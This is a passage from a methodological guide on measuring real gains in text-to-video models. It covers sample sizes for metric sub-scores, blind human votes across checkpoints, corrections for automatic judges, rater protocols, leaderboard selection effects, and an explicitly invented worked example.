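They also score the returning object only in clips where it comes back into clear view. Any sub-score that skips some clips needs the number of clips scored beside it, because that number may differ between models. For example, *Frozen by the Mean* notes that the number of still clips that qualify for VBench's flicker test can differ between methods.

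A sub-score is also noisy when it is based on few clips. In that paper's tests, dynamic degree came from 72 clips per method, so each clip is worth 1.4 points. If 60% of the clips move, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, enough to shift the VBench Total by 0.7. A full VBench run uses 6,230 clips, according to Inbasekar and colleagues, with five per prompt for most sub-scores. The extra clips reduce the noise, but by less than the same number of independent clips would, because clips made from the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

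For motion, it helps to report both the typical amount of movement and the share of clips that pass a threshold. Measuring diversity requires many clips from the same prompt. VBench-2.0 uses 20 per prompt for its diversity score and three for most other scores. The evaluator can extract features from each clip, average the distances between all pairs, and compare the result with the old model's. Random faults can also raise this average, so an increase is an improvement only if quality hasn't dropped.

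### Step 6: Ask people at several checkpoints

Raters should vote on several checkpoints from the same training run, including some later than the one intended for release. In each comparison, they see two unlabeled clips made from the same prompt, one from the original model and one from a checkpoint, in random order. The developer then plots each checkpoint's win rate against its score.

If the score and the win rate rise together, the score is still useful. If the win rate levels off while the score keeps rising, further training is probably exploiting the metric. The checkpoints shouldn't be too far apart, since in one CoRe experiment most of the moving clips disappeared within 50 steps.

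Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate favors lucky results, so that win rate will tend to be too high. If five checkpoints are no better than the original, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% significance level by luck, if the tests are independent. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second vote on new prompts, and the second result should be the one published.

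### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people really prefer the new model in a share p of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons must be about

n = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For a win rate of 55%, the part inside the outer brackets is 1.40 / 0.05, or about 28, and its square is about 780.

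| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving a model's lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so 55 wins could mean a true win rate anywhere from about 45% to 65%. A model needs 61 wins out of 100 to pass an exact test, and a model with a true win rate of 55% will do so only about 13% of the time. When it does, the published win rate will be at least six points too high. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a win rate of around 65%, or to notice that a model has collapsed.

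The effect of ties on the number of comparisons needed depends on how the developer calculates the win rate. Suppose 35% of votes go to the new model, 25% to the old one and 40% are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 55%, and detecting it takes about 470 comparisons, because ties add less noise than wins and losses. If the developer instead leaves out ties and the new model wins 55% of the remaining votes, a 40% tie rate raises the number to about 1,300, because only 60% of the comparisons count.

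The treatment of ties also affects the measured accuracy of reward models. KwaiVGI's *VideoGen-RewardBench* compares reward models with human labels on 26,500 pairs of videos. VideoAlign's model is 73.6% accurate when the test leaves out ties and 61.3% accurate when it includes them.

Repeated prompts reduce the information in each vote. If m people judge the same pair of clips and their votes have a correlation of ρ, the number of votes needed is

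780 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Inbasekar and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273 among their raters. Alpha measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it can serve as a rough value for ρ. At that value, collecting five votes per pair would raise the total needed from 780 votes to about 1,640, spread over about 330 prompts. Extra raters can't make up for too few prompts. With one pair of clips for each of 100 prompts, any number of votes would be worth at most about 370 independent ones (100 / 0.273).

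Error margins should allow for this. Inbasekar and colleagues calculated theirs for human ratings by resampling individual votes, even though each pair of clips received 3.6 votes on average. The true margins are therefore probably wider than the roughly 20 points they report. Resampling whole prompts would be safer.

### How large a score difference people can see

A statistically reliable difference in a score may still be too small for anyone to notice. When Unterthiner and colleagues introduced FVD, they tested how large a difference had to be for people to see it. They compared models with an FVD of about 200 or 400 with models that were 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 points worse. For each of these scores they used five models and three videos per model, which gave 1,800 comparisons in total. Up to three raters judged each pair and could say that the two videos looked equally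 good.

When the gap in FVD was under 50 points, raters agreed with FVD at close to the chance rate. Above 50 points, agreement rose quickly. Unterthiner and colleagues counted ratings of equal quality as disagreement, so part of the low agreement at small gaps came from raters who saw no difference. This is expected in a test of how large an FVD gap must be before people see a difference.

The figure of 50 is specific to that experiment, which used 2018 models, short clips of a robot arm and only 256 real videos. FVD values depend on all of these. The method works for any metric. To apply it to the VBench Total, a developer could take pairs of models whose scores differ by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 points, collect several hundred votes at each gap, and find the smallest gap at which people reliably prefer the higher-scoring model. The pairs should include models trained in different ways, because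 a gap between two ordinary models may be easier to see than an equal gap produced by training on the score.

Two models with the same score may also produce videos that look different. Unterthiner and colleagues chose ten models whose FVD was identical to four or five digits and asked raters to compare their videos. Two raters agreed 79.3% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that people could tell apart models with the same FVD, though some of the matching answers may have been that the videos were equally good.

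### Correcting automatic scores with a small human sample

Automatic judges can rate thousands of clips but may be biased, while human votes are reliable on average but few. Prediction-powered inference, which *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates with 100 human labels and 5,000 automatic ones, combines the two. The estimate is

λ × (automatic average on the large set) + (human average − λ × automatic average, both on the small set)

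where λ controls how much weight the automatic judge gets.

Suppose a language model compares the old and new versions on 5,000 prompts and picks the new one 62% of the time. People compare the versions on another 200 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, and prefer the new one 56% of the time. On those 200, the language model picks the new one 65% of the time, so it seems to overrate the new version by 9 points. With λ at 1, the corrected win rate is 62 + (56 − 65) = 53%. With λ at 0.5, it is 0.5 × 62 + (56 − 0.5 × 65) = 54.5%.

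The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both automatic averages equally. This works for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is very inaccurate. λ only affects how much the estimate varies. The best value is higher when the judge's scores follow the votes closely. If the scores don't follow the votes at all, the best value is zero, which ignores the judge.

An automatic judge that agrees only weakly with human votes saves little human labeling. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when the automatic set is much larger than the human one, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic differences. In a close contest, a judge that agrees with 75% of individual votes has a correlation of about 0.5 and saves about a quarter of the human labels. In the example, that reduces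 the margin of error only from 6.9 points to about 6.0. The weighted scores in WorldJen predicted 62.6% of votes, which would save only about 6% of the labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on machine translation, so how much it saves for video is still unknown.

The correction holds only while the generator stays the same, because it depends on the clips people rated coming from the same model, settings and kind of prompt as the rest. After another 500 training steps, the judge might prefer the new version 70% of the time. Subtracting the old 9 points would give 61%, but if the training had exploited the judge's weaknesses, people might prefer the new version less than 50% of the time. Each new checkpoint, sampler or prompt rewriter therefore needs its own sample of human ratings. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) likewise limits its advice to fixed sets of outputs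 and leaves open whether corrections transfer to new sets, which needs further testing. It recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

How the developer chooses clips for rating also matters. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work of this kind assumes that the choice doesn't depend on earlier votes. A developer who keeps sending raters the comparisons with the closest votes so far needs a method designed for that kind of selection.

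### What human ratings miss

All these checks use human votes as the reference, but people often disagree. Agreement between WorldJen's raters was 66.9%. One of those raters, a co-author of the study, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If other raters are about as consistent, most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste or attention between people, and more votes from one person won't remove it. A 55% win rate may mean that everyone slightly prefers the new model, or that one group likes it very much and another dislikes it.

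Raters may also favour vivid or polished pictures. When Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights to Gemini's marks, composition and colour harmony together got 21% of the total, while the amount of motion and the realism of people got none. They caution against reading much into individual weights. Raters also don't always reward strong colour, and they preferred the original model's videos to the over-coloured ones from DanceGRPO's longer training.

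A developer can test how much stronger colour affects the vote by adding a control. Raters compare the old model's clips with copies that have slightly higher saturation and contrast. If the copies win 54% of the time, a new model that beats the old one 55% of the time may have gained little except stronger colour.

Votes on single pairs of clips also don't measure diversity, so a generator that made the same beautiful clip every time could win every comparison. To reveal the repetition, evaluators could show raters a grid of several clips from each generator for the same prompt and ask separately which set is more varied.

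Public voting sites are also weak because developers can choose what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a voting site for language models, and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even if the versions are identical. If 27 equally good versions each had a random rating error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top one would score about 20 points above its true rating. That excess would fade as the released version collected new votes. Choosing versions that suit the site's voters has a more lasting effect, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls overfitting to Arena. It estimates that even limited extra Arena data can bring relative gains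 of up to 112% on a test set drawn from the same source.

This evidence concerns language models. The same thing could happen with public video rankings, which also depend on anonymous votes and on what developers submit, but no comparable audit of a video ranking seems to exist. Until one does, a developer's own blind test is easier to check than a place on a public ranking, if the developer publishes the prompts and checkpoints.

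### Published protocols for rating video

*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2024) reviewed 89 papers on video generation and found that 44 used only automatic metrics. Many of the others had people evaluate fewer than 100 samples per model. Only eight papers trained the raters they had recruited themselves, and only two of those eight checked whether the raters agreed.

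Raters using the T2VHE protocol answer six questions about each pair of videos, covering picture quality, consistency over time, motion, match to the prompt, ethics and overall preference. They first read a definition of each quality and study worked examples. In a pilot with 200 pairs, this training raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between laboratory recruits and experienced crowd workers from 0.185 to 0.411 for picture quality and from 0.167 to 0.281 for overall preference. Only the trained recruits ranked the models in the same order as the crowd workers.

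Training may teach raters to look for things that ordinary viewers would ignore, so it makes most sense for specific questions. For overall preference, a developer could also ask untrained viewers.

T2VHE handles ties with the Rao–Kupper model, which extends Bradley–Terry. If two models have strengths a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

a / (a + θb)

where a larger θ means more ties. With equal strengths and θ at 2, each model wins a third of the time and a third of the comparisons are ties.

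The protocol also drops comparisons whose outcome is already clear, which reduced the average workload from 2,000 pairs to 1,068 with the same final ranking. This works better for ranking models than for measuring how far ahead one is, because most of the dropped pairs involved Gen2, the clear leader, and its estimated score became less precise. The method also uses automatic scores to decide which pairs people should see first, so a random order is safer when those scores are in doubt.

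WorldJen's protocol is simpler and focuses on how people watch the clips. Raters can't vote until both clips have loaded and 10 seconds have passed, and a reminder to take a break appears every 50 pairs. Raters must choose a winner, but can call it much, clearly or slightly better. These labels were hard to compare between people, since one rater chose "much better" for 5.2% of pairs and another for 62.6%. The ratings therefore use only the choice of winner.

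Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation*, replaced preference with a checklist. They asked 20 people why they disliked certain clips, then reduced the answers to ten kinds of fault in appearance, motion and camera work. Raters marked each fault as present or absent in 80,000 videos. Raters' taste for vivid colour is less likely to affect a checklist like this, which also shows what went wrong. But a clip with little or no motion may have none of the listed faults, so the checklist should be used with a measure of motion.

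### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes a video model for 800 steps and reports that its VBench Total rose 1.5 points, from 83.6 to 85.1. The starting score is close to the 83.64 that *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) reports for a fast version of Wan-1.3B. The sub-scores use VBench's usual weights and bounds.

| Sub-score | Before | After | Effect on Total |
|---|---|---|---|
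| Aesthetic quality | 63.0 | 71.0 | +0.98 |
| Imaging quality | 68.0 | 72.3 | +0.53 |
| Four steadiness measures (rescaled average) | 96.1 | 97.2 | +0.57 |
| Dynamic degree | 65.3 | 55.6 | −0.60 |
| Semantic score | 80.8 | 80.9 | +0.02 |

The list of scorers from step 1 shows that the training reward included the LAION aesthetic predictor, so the rise in aesthetic quality isn't independent evidence. Without that sub-score, only 0.5 points of the gain remain. The developer also chose the final checkpoint by its VBench Total, so those 0.5 points aren't independent evidence either.

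The held-out metrics from step 2 barely change. The distance from real footage, measured with VideoMAE-v2 features, falls by 2%, but changing only the random seed shifts it by 3%. Scores from a language model of a different family show no change in how well the videos match their prompts.

In step 3, freezing the old model's clips lowers its Quality score by 2.6 points, so stillness alone can't explain the gain. Blurring them lowers the Total too. But increasing their saturation by 20% raises aesthetic quality by 3 points, which adds almost 0.4 to the Total. In step 4, real footage scores 57 for aesthetic quality, below both versions of the model. The model's rise from 63 to 71 on that measure therefore isn't evidence of more realistic video.

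The drop in dynamic degree is seven clips out of 72 and could be due to chance, so for step 5 the developer generates clips for 400 more prompts that call for movement. The share of clips that move falls from 66% to 57%, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. With 20 clips per prompt, diversity is 12% lower than before.

For step 6, raters compare each of four checkpoints with the original model and can't choose a tie. Each checkpoint gets one vote on each of 800 prompts, so the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

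| Training step | VBench Total | Clips that move | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.6 | 66% | – |
| 200 | 84.2 | 66% | 54% |
| 400 | 84.6 | 65% | 57% |
| 600 | 84.9 | 61% | 55% |
| 800 | 85.1 | 57% | 52% |

The score rises throughout, but the win rate seems to peak around step 400. When asked separately about the last checkpoint's picture quality and motion, raters prefer its picture quality 58% of the time and its motion 43% of the time.

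Because step 400 had the best of four results, the developer repeats that vote with 800 new prompts. The win rate is 55.5%, with a range of 52% to 59%. In another 800 votes, raters prefer over-saturated copies of the original clips to the untouched ones 51% of the time, so stronger colour probably doesn't account for the whole lead.

The developer could claim that the step-800 model has a higher VBench Total and more attractive frames, but would have to add that its videos move less and vary less, and that the vote didn't show an overall preference for them. The step-400 checkpoint supports a better claim, even though its score rose less. Its VBench Total is 1.0 points higher than the original's, its clips move about as often, and people preferred it in about 55% of blind comparisons.
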